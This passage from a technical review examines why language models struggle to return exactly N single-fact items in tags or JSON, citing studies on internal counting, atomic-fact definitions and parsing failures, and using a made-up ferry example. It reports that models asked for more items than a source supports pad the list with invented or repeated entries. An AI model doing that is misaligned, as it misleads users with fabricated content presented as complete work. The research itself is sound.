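To choose a token, a model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction score highest. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, May 2026) found that the direction encoding the count was almost perpendicular to the stored vectors for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032, where 0 is exactly perpendicular. If this is right, the model encodes the count in a form that has little effect on the digits' scores.

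Garcia tested this by retraining only the stored vectors of nine digits in Qwen3-8B. Retraining them raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could generate freely. A small adjustment to the attention layers achieved 83% accuracy in free generation. So the digit vectors are at most part of the problem, and Garcia concludes that attention also fails to carry the count to where the model uses it.

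The angle is weak evidence. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02, so nearly every direction in the model is almost perpendicular to the digit vectors. The attention adjustment also raised accuracy sharply without making the early count direction any less perpendicular to them. Garcia's main probes read an average over the positions of the counted items, but the model answers from the end of the prompt, so a count could be readable at the items and never reach the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by probing the answer position.

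A model may not use the count that a probe reads from its activations, because a probe can pick up anything that varies with the count, such as the length of the prompt. Dai and Fan tested whether six open models use the count by changing their activations along the direction that the probe read. This almost never changed the answer when they did it at the final token, but it did in three of the models when they did it across the positions of the items. Probes can also be inaccurate outside the range of list lengths they were fitted to. One that Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list.

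These studies do not establish that models keep a correct count while writing twenty facts and fail only in reporting it. Neither Ait Hou and colleagues nor Garcia tested a list that the model was still writing. Their models are also far behind the frontier. The largest has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and Garcia's have at most 14 billion. More fundamentally, a model stops after twenty facts by outputting an end marker instead of another opening tag. It never has to output the number 20, so a fault in choosing digits might not affect when it stops.

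### Keeping count while writing

The chance of an exact list depends on a series of stopping decisions. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model ends the list after item i, given that it got that far. Then

$$P(\text{exactly } N \text{ items}) = s_N \prod_{i=1}^{N-1} (1 - s_i)$$

If the model stopped with a probability of 5% after every item, its lists would average twenty items, but only 1.9% of them would have exactly twenty. If it never stopped before item 18, stopped 5% of the time after each of items 18 and 19, and stopped 90% of the time after item 20, 81% of its lists would have exactly twenty. A high success rate requires the stopping probability to jump abruptly at item 20, so the model's internal state has to clearly distinguish nineteen items from twenty.

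The closest evidence comes from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, in which Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in long passages and asked models how many there were. Without reasoning, in passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across twelve groups of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning, which let the models list the records one by one before giving a total, raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passage lengths.

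Shan and colleagues then looked at the activations of Qwen3-8B. When the model answered directly, its attention spread over all the records. When it wrote a list, its attention moved from one record to the next, and its activations tracked the count much more clearly. Simple classifiers could identify which of ten items it was 98% of the time from the activations at the end of each written item, compared with 46% from those at the records in the original passage.

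The 98% comes from lists that the model had numbered, so the numbering could account for some of it. But key parts of the mechanism also appeared when the model was told to write unnumbered bullets with reasoning turned off, and experiments that altered the activations suggest that the model uses the counter. Writing items one after another therefore seems to create a running count even without labels, which should help with the ferry list. But the task in these experiments was easier in one respect, because the model copied records until none were left and never had to compare its counter with a target and stop there.

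### Running out of material, or having too much

A model that counts correctly can still produce too few items if it can't recall enough facts to fill the list. *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), measures how often this happens when the model must answer from memory. Every correct answer has 3 to 10 elements, and the prompt states that range. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran record "too few elements" when a list has only one or two.

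| Model | Too few elements, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 20.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in the Qwen models and had mixed effects in the three closed models. Gemma also improved, but partly because it more often gave no list at all (9.5% of answers, up from 2.0%).

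These figures combine failures to follow the stated range with gaps in knowledge. If a model has learned only two of four award winners and lists those two without guessing the rest, *ListQA* still marks the format as wrong. This may have happened with GPT-5.4 mini. With reasoning on, it produced more short lists, but the share of its listed elements that matched the reference rose from 44% to 52%, which would fit with it leaving out doubtful ones. Longer lists are not necessarily much more accurate. Qwen 3.5 27B almost stopped giving short lists, but its factual accuracy score rose only from 14.8 to 18.2 out of 100.

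When a request asks for more items than the source contains, models tend to add entries to make up the difference. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open models to extract items from real documents that often contained fewer than requested. One email contained a single request, but when the output schema required at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, a remark from the next sentence, and "Thanks, Alan". Even without a schema, writing "up to k" in the prompt raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 42.7%, although a shorter list would have satisfied the instruction. "Exactly k" made lists longer still, by 0.1 entries on average and by 0.9 for Gemma 4 31B.

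The same thing happens when models write from memory. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026), asking for 20 to 30 side effects lowered precision (the share of listed effects that were correct) by 0.09 to 0.52, depending on the model, but barely changed recall (the share of true side effects that the model listed). Barali and Paudel describe an earlier experiment in which Ivgi and colleagues asked for 25 facts when at most ten existed. The models listed correct facts first, then invented some, then repeated themselves.

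The ferry list can therefore have the right number of items and still be a bad list. If the description contains only fifteen facts, the model can reach twenty by splitting facts, repeating them or inventing more. If there is too much material, the model has to leave some out before it is clear how much space the rest will need. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that, without an outline fixed in advance, a model writing an exhaustive list has no way to check whether the list is complete, so it skips some elements and repeats others. The paper proposes fixing the outline first and filling it in over several attempts.

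### Numbering the items or counting down

If the internal count is unreliable, the model can write the count into the text. Here are items 18 and 19 of a ferry list in three formats:

```
Unnumbered
<fact>The buoy had drifted 300 metres.</fact>
<fact>Ansel Line operated the ferry.</fact>

Numbered
<fact n="18">The buoy had drifted 300 metres.</fact>
<fact n="19">Ansel Line operated the ferry.</fact>

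Counting down
<fact left="3">The buoy had drifted 300 metres.</fact>
<fact left="2">Ansel Line operated the ferry.</fact>
```

After the second line, the model should write one more fact and then stop. In the unnumbered version, its only record of progress is nineteen closing tags spread over a few hundred tokens, and it has to tell nineteen from twenty by the faint difference described earlier. In the numbered version, it can add one to the last label and compare the result with the 20 in the prompt. If the labels count down instead, it subtracts one each time and stops after the item labelled 1, so it needs the target only for the first label, and the stopping rule is the same for every list length.

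Writing the items out helps models count those in a finished list. When Ait Hou and colleagues told models to enumerate the items before answering, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B reached 98 to 100% accuracy, and OLMo 2 32B did almost as well.

For text that the model is writing itself, the best evidence concerns words. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to put a marker before every word, starting from the target length and falling by one each time. A program removed the markers afterwards. In one test, the models wrote English passages with targets between 1 and 1,000 words:

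| Model | Exact length, plain instruction | Exact length, countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |

The gains are very large for most models. The exception is o4-mini, a reasoning model that was already fairly good without the countdown. With it, o4-mini hit the exact length slightly more often, but its average error grew from 4% of the target to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee also compared the countdown with methods that revise an answer over several rounds, but they didn't compare it with counting up, so their results don't show whether counting down works better than counting up.

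Putting a countdown marker before every word also makes it harder to write well. On a set of varied questions with exact word limits, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 9.7% to 74.9%, but a model judge's quality score for the answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06. (The abstract's figure of "above 95%" doesn't match the detailed results.) When GPT-4.1 first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, it hit the exact length 66.9% of the time and its quality score rose to 5.33, presumably because the draft let it work out what to say before it had to count. Numbering twenty facts should reduce quality much less, since the numbers interrupt the text only between items.

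Labels can also be wrong. On a benchmark with targets of up to 8,192 words, 87% of the countdown's failures were one word short because the model had merged a marker with the word after it. In a numbered list, a model that skips from 13 to 15 will end at 20 with only 19 items. A verifier should therefore count the items themselves and use the labels only to locate the mistake. It may also need to remove the labels before running other checks. Vasileva had to exclude some combinations of constraints because programs that looked for digits also counted the list numbers, so numbered lists failed rules such as "use no digits".

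### Few direct tests

Few published studies seem to test how often current models return exactly N items when asked to. Barali and Paudel come closest with their "exactly k" prompts, but they ask for at most five items and mainly measure how much stating a number lengthens the list when the document contains too few items. Some *ListQA* questions specify a number, such as the first four winners of an award, but none of the benchmark's scores measures how often models return exactly that many items. Vasileva's benchmark includes requests for exact numbers of words, sentences and lines, usually combined with other constraints.

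In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 recent models for 294 integers in a single response, to see whether the choice of numbers reveals which model wrote them. To make the sequences comparable, they kept only the first 294 integers of every answer that had at least that many. This removes the difference between a model that stopped at 294 and one that went on to 310, so the truncated sequences can't show how often models produced exactly the number requested.

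A direct test would be easy to run. It would supply a text with clearly more than N facts, so that no model needs to pad, and vary only N and the labels. Until someone publishes such a test, anyone building a pipeline has to measure a current model's error rate on an unnumbered list of twenty facts themselves.

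## Putting one fact in each item

The sample ferry list includes the item "Ines Tolland led the inquiry, which blamed a drifting buoy", and most readers would agree that it states two facts. Another item, "The Calder Rose ran aground on 14 March 2019", passed as one fact even though it gives both an event and its date. Whether that is fair, and how many facts the list contains, depends on how "fact" is defined.

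Most research on putting one fact in each item comes from automated fact-checking, where a program breaks a long text into small claims and checks each one. Researchers call these claims atomic facts, atomic claims or subclaims.

### One sentence under three definitions

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential system of this kind, defines an atomic fact as a short sentence "conveying one piece of information", but doesn't define a piece. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) calls the notion of "atomic" both "subjective and ambiguous". Later papers have tried to be more exact, but their definitions give different answers even for a sentence as simple as "She won a medal at the European Championships in 1986".

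One approach defines a fact as the smallest unit that can be verified. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses statements that contain a single proposition and can be verified without the rest of the text. The medal sentence is one such statement once a name replaces "she", since a single results table could confirm it. *PACE* (2026), whose prompt extracts facts for a knowledge base, similarly defines an atomic fact as one unit of stored knowledge, "not as the shortest possible text fragment", and keeps closely related details of an event together.

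Another approach breaks a sentence into events and their participants. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, start from Bertrand Russell's view that an atomic fact is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They combine it with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory in linguistics that treats an event as an individual too. In that style, the medal sentence says that there was an event e and a medal m such that

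$$\text{winning}(e) \wedge \text{medal}(m) \wedge \text{agent}(e, \text{she}) \wedge \text{object}(e, m) \wedge \text{at}(e, \text{Championships}) \wedge \text{in}(e, 1986)$$

In ordinary English, these six conditions come to about three facts: she won a medal, she won it at the European Championships, and she won it in 1986.

The third definition requires a fact to be indivisible. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) say that an atomic claim should be impossible to split into simpler ones "without loss of meaning". Their use of Russell suggests three facts, but the condition about meaning suggests one. Suppose she won a European medal in 1982 and a national medal in 1986. Then "She won a medal at the European Championships" and "She won a medal in 1986" are both true, but the original sentence is false. The formula avoids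 this problem because all its conditions describe the same event e. Separate sentences avoid it only if each identifies the event, as in "Her European Championships medal came in 1986", which repeats part of another item.

The Tolland item contains two facts under all three definitions. The item about the grounding and its date contains two facts only if each detail of an event counts as a separate fact. A request for "one fact per item" doesn't specify which definition applies.

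Even detailed instructions can leave room for disagreement about what counts as one fact. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts and revised them several times. Human annotators and seven language models, all now old, still disagreed about how finely to split conditions and lists. One example from the paper is "The dog was brown and very tall", which some people would count as one fact and others as two. Only three of the documents had two human annotators, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of disagreement than of how common they are.

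### How far the counts differ

Wanner and colleagues measured the disagreement by applying several decomposition methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct wrote the subclaims for every method. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the range as 20.2 to 32.9 subclaims per biography. That range leaves out Wanner and colleagues' own event-based method, which produced 43.5, more than twice the lowest count.

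The examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction. Two methods with the same examples but differently worded instructions produced 32.6 and 32.9 subclaims per biography, and identical output for one test sentence. To get a particular level of detail in a list of facts, it therefore probably helps to show the model a few items split to that level.

The choice of method matters less for fact-checking than for these counts. Wikipedia supported between 33% and 35% of subclaims for all five methods that prompted a model to split the sentences. A percentage changes little if a method splits true and false sentences equally finely, but an exact count still rises with finer splitting.

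Even with newer models, methods for extracting claims disagree about how many a text contains. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three methods using the same model, Qwen3.5-397B. On 157 biographies, the methods produced similar totals, from 3,253 to 3,567 claims. On 200 answers about more abstract subjects, the totals ranged from 5,198 to 10,686. The method with the lowest total represents every fact as a subject, a relation and an object. This should produce small pieces and therefore a high total, so the method presumably left a lot out.

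### Merging facts and splitting them too far

A list can break the one-fact rule by merging facts, as the Tolland item does. Even methods designed to prevent merging often do it. When Wanner and colleagues examined a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, all the methods except the coarsest combined his bachelor's and master's degrees in a single subclaim. If one half of a merged item is wrong, a checker has to reject the whole item or add a category for partly correct ones.

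The opposite error is splitting a text so finely that some pieces are trivial or meaningless. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". A parser-based method that Wanner and colleagues tested turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". In *CLATTER* (2025), a sample decomposition meant to guide the model splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint".

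Other pieces make sense but no longer stand alone. A program that reads each item separately can't use "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", because nothing in the item identifies him.

Splitting can also destroy the connection between two facts. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which describes a system for splitting sentences and repairing bad splits, discusses the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." It splits this into one claim about the crash and another about the website. The paper notes that the second claim has lost its time, but the split also removes the causal link, which may be the most important part of the sentence. The split still scores perfectly on the paper's measures of atomicity and of preserving names and numbers. In the ferry list, the separate items "The Calder Rose ran aground" and "A buoy had drifted 300 metres"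 would lose the inquiry's main finding in the same way.

### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett argue that fully atomic facts are the wrong target because they can be "too atomic" to interpret. They propose "molecular facts", which contain just enough context to stand alone. A molecular fact has to meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the statement must mean what the original claim meant in its context. It has to make clear which people, places and events it is about.
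- **Minimality.** Among the versions that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

If M is the set of standalone versions of a claim, and E(m) is the set of documents that support version m, the second criterion selects

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

"Jason Martin, a rugby player" is a better description than "Jason Martin, a former player for North Queensland Cowboys" if both identify the right man, because more documents will confirm the first.

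Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 Turbo identify the subject of each claim, decide whether the name was ambiguous, and add a distinguishing detail where necessary. They tested the results on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker reached the same verdict as human annotators, using a document about the right person, for 68.7% of the atomic claims and 74.7% of the molecular ones. A simpler prompt that just asked the model to add context did slightly better, at 76.2%, but often added too much. In a small sample of 25 claims from each method, checked by hand, the researchers judged 52% of the molecular claims minimal and unambiguous, compared with 16% for the simpler prompt.

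In a list of facts, the context needed to make one item clear is often the content of another. "It was carrying 212 passengers" is unclear on its own because it doesn't name the ship. "The Calder Rose, a ferry that ran aground outside Port Ansel in 2019, was carrying 212 passengers" is clear, but it repeats several facts that probably have their own items. "The Calder Rose was carrying 212 passengers when it ran aground" is a reasonable compromise, since the description mentions only one ship of that name.

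Liu and colleagues offer a useful rule for deciding which details belong together. They represent a fact as a core statement plus optional qualifiers, such as a time or a condition. A detail is a qualifier if it modifies the core statement, and a separate fact if it is a general property of someone or something mentioned there. By this rule, "in 2020" stays with the replacement of the buoy, but "Tolland is a retired judge" is a separate fact. They score each qualifier separately, so a wrong year doesn't make the whole fact count as wrong.

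### When the count and the one-fact rule conflict

If a source contains more facts than the number of items the user asks for, the model must leave facts out or merge them. If it contains fewer, the model must split facts further, repeat some or invent new ones. The number of facts depends on how a fact is defined, so the same source can have too many for a request under one definition and too few under another.

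In the ferry example, suppose the list may include only the main events, not the weather, the ship's history or the hearings. The table counts the facts first with each event's date and place in the same item as the event, and then with those details in separate items.

| Part of the description | Details kept together | Details split off |
|---|---|---|
| The grounding: ship, sandbank, place, date | 1 | 5 |
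| Passengers and deaths | 2 | 2 |
| The rescue and the crew's village | 2 | 3 |
| The inquiry: leader, her profession, finding, distance | 4 | 4 |
| Ansel Line: operator, new buoy | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **17** |

If the user asks for eight items, the model has too many facts under either definition. It can either leave out at least three or merge some, as in "The retired judge Ines Tolland led the inquiry". Leaving facts out is better because the request doesn't require the list to cover the whole description. If the user also wanted full coverage, the request would be impossible to satisfy.

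If the user asks for twenty items, even the finer count is three short. Splitting the date of the grounding into a day, a month and a year adds two more, both nearly useless. For the twentieth, the model could restate an existing fact ("All the passengers survived") or invent one ("The lifeboat crew received an award"). The restatement would pass the four checks, since none of them covers repetition, but it would add nothing to the list. Inventing a fact is worse, but a checker that looks only for contradictions would miss it.

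Fourteen items is too many if each item is a whole event and too few if each is a single fact. The model can reach fourteen by splitting the grounding into four facts and keeping the other events whole. Each item is then defensible, but the list mixes two definitions of an item, so a judge that applies either one strictly will find fault with it.

The full description almost certainly has more than twenty facts. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts in about 155 words. At that density, 600 words would contain about 135 facts, and a narrative with half that density would still contain more than 60. In the ferry request, the model therefore mainly has to choose which facts to include, and it may merge some because it selects too many for twenty items. In the sample reply, splitting the Tolland item would separate the merged facts and bring the list from 19 items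 to the required 20.

The padding experiments by Barali and Paudel, described earlier, show what happens when N is larger than F. No published experiments seem to lower N below F and measure how often models merge facts instead of leaving some out. Pipeline designers can avoid the worst case by asking for clearly fewer items than the source has facts, or for a range.

### How well models split text

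Tran and colleagues had four models split compound sentences into atomic claims, without requiring a set number of claims. A program then flagged claims that still contained more than one clause of certain kinds.

| Model | Flagged, social-media-style sentences | Flagged, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 2.6% |

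Even the low rates matter for a long list, because if each item independently had a 2.6% chance of being flagged, 41% of twenty-item lists would contain at least one flagged item. These models are small or from 2025, so current frontier models may well do better. But the task was easier than the ferry request, because the models could write as many claims as they needed.

Working through the source one sentence at a time may help. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, compared this with splitting a whole response at once. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched facts written by humans.

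| Model | Separate step for context: by sentence | Separate step: whole response | Single step: by sentence | Single step: whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.0 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4 | 79.7 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

The separate step replaces pronouns and vague references with names. With this step, going sentence by sentence scored 1.7 to 3.2 points higher than handling the whole response at once. Wan and colleagues conclude that working in smaller chunks is "crucial for performance", which is too strong, because all three models did slightly better with the whole response when they resolved references and split the text in a single step. The human reference facts were also organised by sentence, which may have favoured the sentence-by-sentence method.

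For the ferry request, a model that sees one sentence at a time also can't control the total number of items. A pipeline could first extract all the facts this way and then select twenty, so the model never has to split or merge a fact to reach the count.

### Scoring atomicity

Human annotators are the usual standard for judging whether items are atomic, but they need a shared definition, and the disagreements that Schmidt and colleagues found show how hard it is to establish one. Reported agreement rates can also mislead. Min and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 88 to 96% of the time, but they were judging whether Wikipedia supported each fact. A different group of annotators had already made the list of facts by revising a draft from InstructGPT, so the model's way of splitting sentences probably influenced the list.

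Model judges are cheaper but also disagree about individual items. Liu and colleagues had two large models look for misused qualifiers, including ones that should have been separate facts. On the biographies, one judge reported misuse at a rate of 1.34% and the other at 1.08%, which matches 21 and 17 of the 1,568 facts that had qualifiers. The totals are close, but the judges often flagged different facts. The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa,

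$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the judges agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.41. Together with the two rates, this implies that the judges agreed on 98.6% of these facts, but almost entirely because both passed most of them. Only about 8 facts were flagged by both. Such judges may be good enough to compare two methods, but a pipeline that discards whatever a judge flags would discard quite different items depending on the judge.

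Tran and colleagues used a program that analyses grammar and gives the same answer every time. It flags joined clauses that each have their own subject, adverbial clauses (such as those beginning with "because"), and relative clauses with their own subject. In a manual check of 200 claims, its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 19% for a search for words such as "and" and "but". But grammar is only a rough guide to the number of facts. As described, the rules would pass "Ines Tolland led the inquiry and blamed a drifting buoy", because the second verb has no subject of its own. They would flag "The ferry ran aground because a buoy had drifted", although the causal link may be the one fact the item is meant to state.

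Another option is to compare the model's items with a reference list, but the score then depends on how finely the reference splits the text. Suppose the reference has two items and the model correctly splits the same content into five. If each reference item can match only one of the model's, at least three of the five count as wrong. Tran and colleagues avoid this by matching every item to its closest counterpart, even if several items share one. This method scores fine splits more fairly, but it is also lenient towards merging, since an item that combines two reference facts can be fairly similar to both.

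Even with this more lenient matching, better splitting can lower the score. On the Wikipedia sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest flagged claims but the lowest similarity to the reference (0.869, compared with 0.904 for Qwen3-8B). Human editors made the references by splitting each sentence into just two. In one example, a single reference sentence covers both of a politician's ministerial posts. A model wrote a separate claim for each post, as the one-fact rule requires, and scored 0.858.

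Wanner and colleagues count how many of the subclaims the original sentence supports, without comparing them to a reference. A higher count is better, so the measure penalises merging facts and inventing them, but not splitting them too far. A method could raise its score by adding "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" to every list that mentions the date.

Training a model on lists of claims written by annotators can teach it their conventions. The Chinese benchmark by Zhang, Fan and colleagues has 4,956 human-written claims from 500 answers. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 21 out of 100 for claims that matched the reference word for word. After training on 350 of the answers, it scored 41. Some of the gain may reflect better splitting, but an exact match also requires the annotators' wording and level of detail. A low exact-match score therefore doesn't show that a model puts two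 facts in one item.

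## Returning the requested tags or JSON

Before a program can count the facts in a reply or check what they say, it has to find them. The ferry request asks for `<fact>` tags, but many pipelines use JSON instead, and would ask for something like this:

```
{"facts": [
  {"fact": "The Calder Rose ran aground on 14 March 2019."},
  {"fact": "The ferry was carrying 212 passengers."}
]}
```

Here the format is only an instruction in the prompt, which the model may or may not follow. (Some providers can also enforce a schema while the model writes.)

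### From reply to data

A careful program handles the reply in four steps:

1. It checks why the model stopped. Most providers return a "finish reason", which separates replies that ended normally from those that hit the token limit.
2. It finds the part of the reply that contains the data and removes everything around it.
3. It parses that part, which means turning the text into a list or a set of named fields according to the rules of the format.
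4. It validates the result against a schema, checking for required fields, types and limits.

Programs often take shortcuts. For tags, a program can replace steps 2 and 3 with the simple search for tag pairs used earlier on the sample ferry list. For JSON, many programs skip step 2 and send the whole reply to the parser.

The table shows how a single fault affects an otherwise perfect list of twenty facts. XML requires an outer tag around the whole reply, and the ferry request doesn't ask for one, so the XML column shows the results when the program first adds it.

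| Fault | Search for tag pairs | XML parser | JSON parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence before the list | 20 facts | 20 facts | rejects the reply |
| A Markdown fence around the list | 20 facts | 20 facts | rejects the reply |
| One item left unclosed | 19 items, one with two facts | rejects the reply | rejects the reply |
| One item's tag or field renamed | 19 facts | 19 facts | parses, but one item has no "fact" field |
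| A bare `&` in a fact | 20 facts | rejects the reply | 20 facts |
| A bare `"` in a fact | 20 facts | 20 facts | rejects the reply |
| Reply cut off inside item 13 | 12 facts | rejects the reply | rejects the reply |

The tag search nearly always returns something, so its errors are easy to miss. If the model renames a tag or the reply is cut off, the only symptom is a short list, which looks like a counting failure. If the model begins with "Here are twenty facts, each in its own `<fact>` tag:", the search treats that mention as the first opening tag and merges the end of the sentence with the first fact, but the list still has twenty items. Comparing the number of opening tags, closing tags and extracted items would catch this error, as well as unclosed tags and cut-off replies.

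The most common of these faults in the studies below is the Markdown fence, a line of three backticks before and after a block of code. Chat models often put one around JSON so that it displays well. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used a short, simple prompt to ask models to solve arithmetic problems and answer in JSON. Gemma 2 9B got 88% of the answers right and GPT-4o 96%, but none of their replies parsed because both models fenced every reply.

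Removing a fence is easy unless the content includes fences of its own. Opening and closing fences look alike, so an inner fence can end the outer block early. In tests designed to provoke this, *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) found that telling models to use tildes instead of backticks for the outer fence raised the share of correctly bounded replies from 7% to 37%. JSON's braces caused much less trouble, since an opening brace differs from a closing one. But JSON's opening and closing quotation marks are identical, so if a fact contains a ship's name in quotation marks, the first of them ends the string unless the model puts a backslash before it. Models can also add too many backslashes. In two of Galeone and colleagues' runs, Qwen 2.5 7B doubled them in its mathematical notation, and almost none of its output was usable, although many of the answers were right.

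A model can also return valid but useless JSON by renaming the fields or by returning the schema instead of data. *Less Is More* (2026), a report on running small models inside a mobile app, describes a model that was asked for Portuguese text and translated the field names too, writing "dicas" instead of "hints". When a prompt includes a formal schema, the model may copy it back, returning a description of a list of facts without any facts in it. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, had to filter out a simpler version of this error, in which a model asked to name a city in square brackets replied with "[city]".

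Sometimes the reply is fine and the extraction program is at fault. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared a fixed program for scoring mathematics answers with a model judge. The program rejected an answer and the judge accepted it in 3.3% of plain replies, 4.4% of JSON replies, 4.9% of XML replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. In one case the program rejected "10%" because the reference answer was "10".

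### How nine models failed

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) is the most detailed study of these failures in recent models. It covers nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which identified the people, places and other entities in a question, gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, written for Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. The prompt included the schema and asked for JSON only, with "no markdown code fences". When a reply failed, the program sent the error back and the model tried again. Of the resulting 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

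Verma's classifier gives each failure one main category. It first checks the raw text for a code fence, prose before the JSON, or a copy of the schema. It uses the error Pydantic reported only if it finds none of these.

| Main category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier doesn't match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
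| Schema returned in place of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list of allowed values | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other parse error | 1 | 0.1% |

The single "other parse error" was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5 that used 4,096 tokens, the limit. The model probably used them all before writing any visible text, but this can't be confirmed from the log because the program didn't record the finish reason.

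The failure rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%:

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common category | Its share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | fence | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | fence | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | schema returned | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | length | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | identifier pattern | 67% |
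| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | identifier pattern | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | length | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | identifier pattern | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | identifier pattern | 89% |

The overall failure rate of 28.2% is a poor guide to a typical model, because Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate is 9.3%. Haiku put a fence around its first reply at every step of every run (475 times), despite the explicit instruction not to. The shares in the bottom four rows are rough because each is based on 9 to 14 failures.

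### What a fence can hide

When Verma removed the fences from those 681 failed replies and validated the contents again, only 327 (48.0%) passed. Of the other 354, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier that didn't match the pattern, and one lacked a required field.

Here is an invented reply of this kind, using Verma's schema for the fact-gathering step. The schema limits "coverage_notes", a comment on how well the facts cover the question, to 250 characters.

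````
```json
{"facts": [
   {"entity_id": "ines_tolland", "fact": "Ines Tolland led the inquiry.", "relevance": 0.9},
   {"entity_id": "calder_rose", "fact": "The ferry ran aground in 2019.", "relevance": 0.8}],
 "fact_count": 2,
 "coverage_notes": "(280 characters of text)"}
```
````

The parser stops at the first backtick, and Pydantic returns an error like "Invalid JSON: expected value at line 1 column 1". The error is accurate, but it suggests that the JSON is malformed, when the JSON inside the fence is well-formed. It also doesn't mention the 30 extra characters, because validation against the schema never began. The second error, "String should have at most 250 characters", appears only after someone removes the fence.

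Whether a reply is valid once its code fence is removed depends on the model and the task. Without the fences, 90% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies passed, compared with 45% of Haiku's. Among Haiku's first replies, removing the fence made 144 of 166 valid when the model was identifying entities, but only 21 of 166 when it was gathering facts, the step most like the ferry request.

Hidden errors can also make a better prompt look worse in one respect. Verma tried a prompt that showed Haiku one correct and one fenced example. The share of attempts with a fence was 25%, down from 49% with the original prompt, but the share classified as too long was 23%, up from 14%. When length violations in fenced replies are also counted, the share of attempts that broke a length limit was almost the same, at 37% with the new prompt and 38% with the original. The apparent rise in long replies can therefore come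 entirely from fences no longer hiding them. The two sets of questions weren't matched, so the study doesn't show how well the new prompt works.

### Similar failure rates, different fixes
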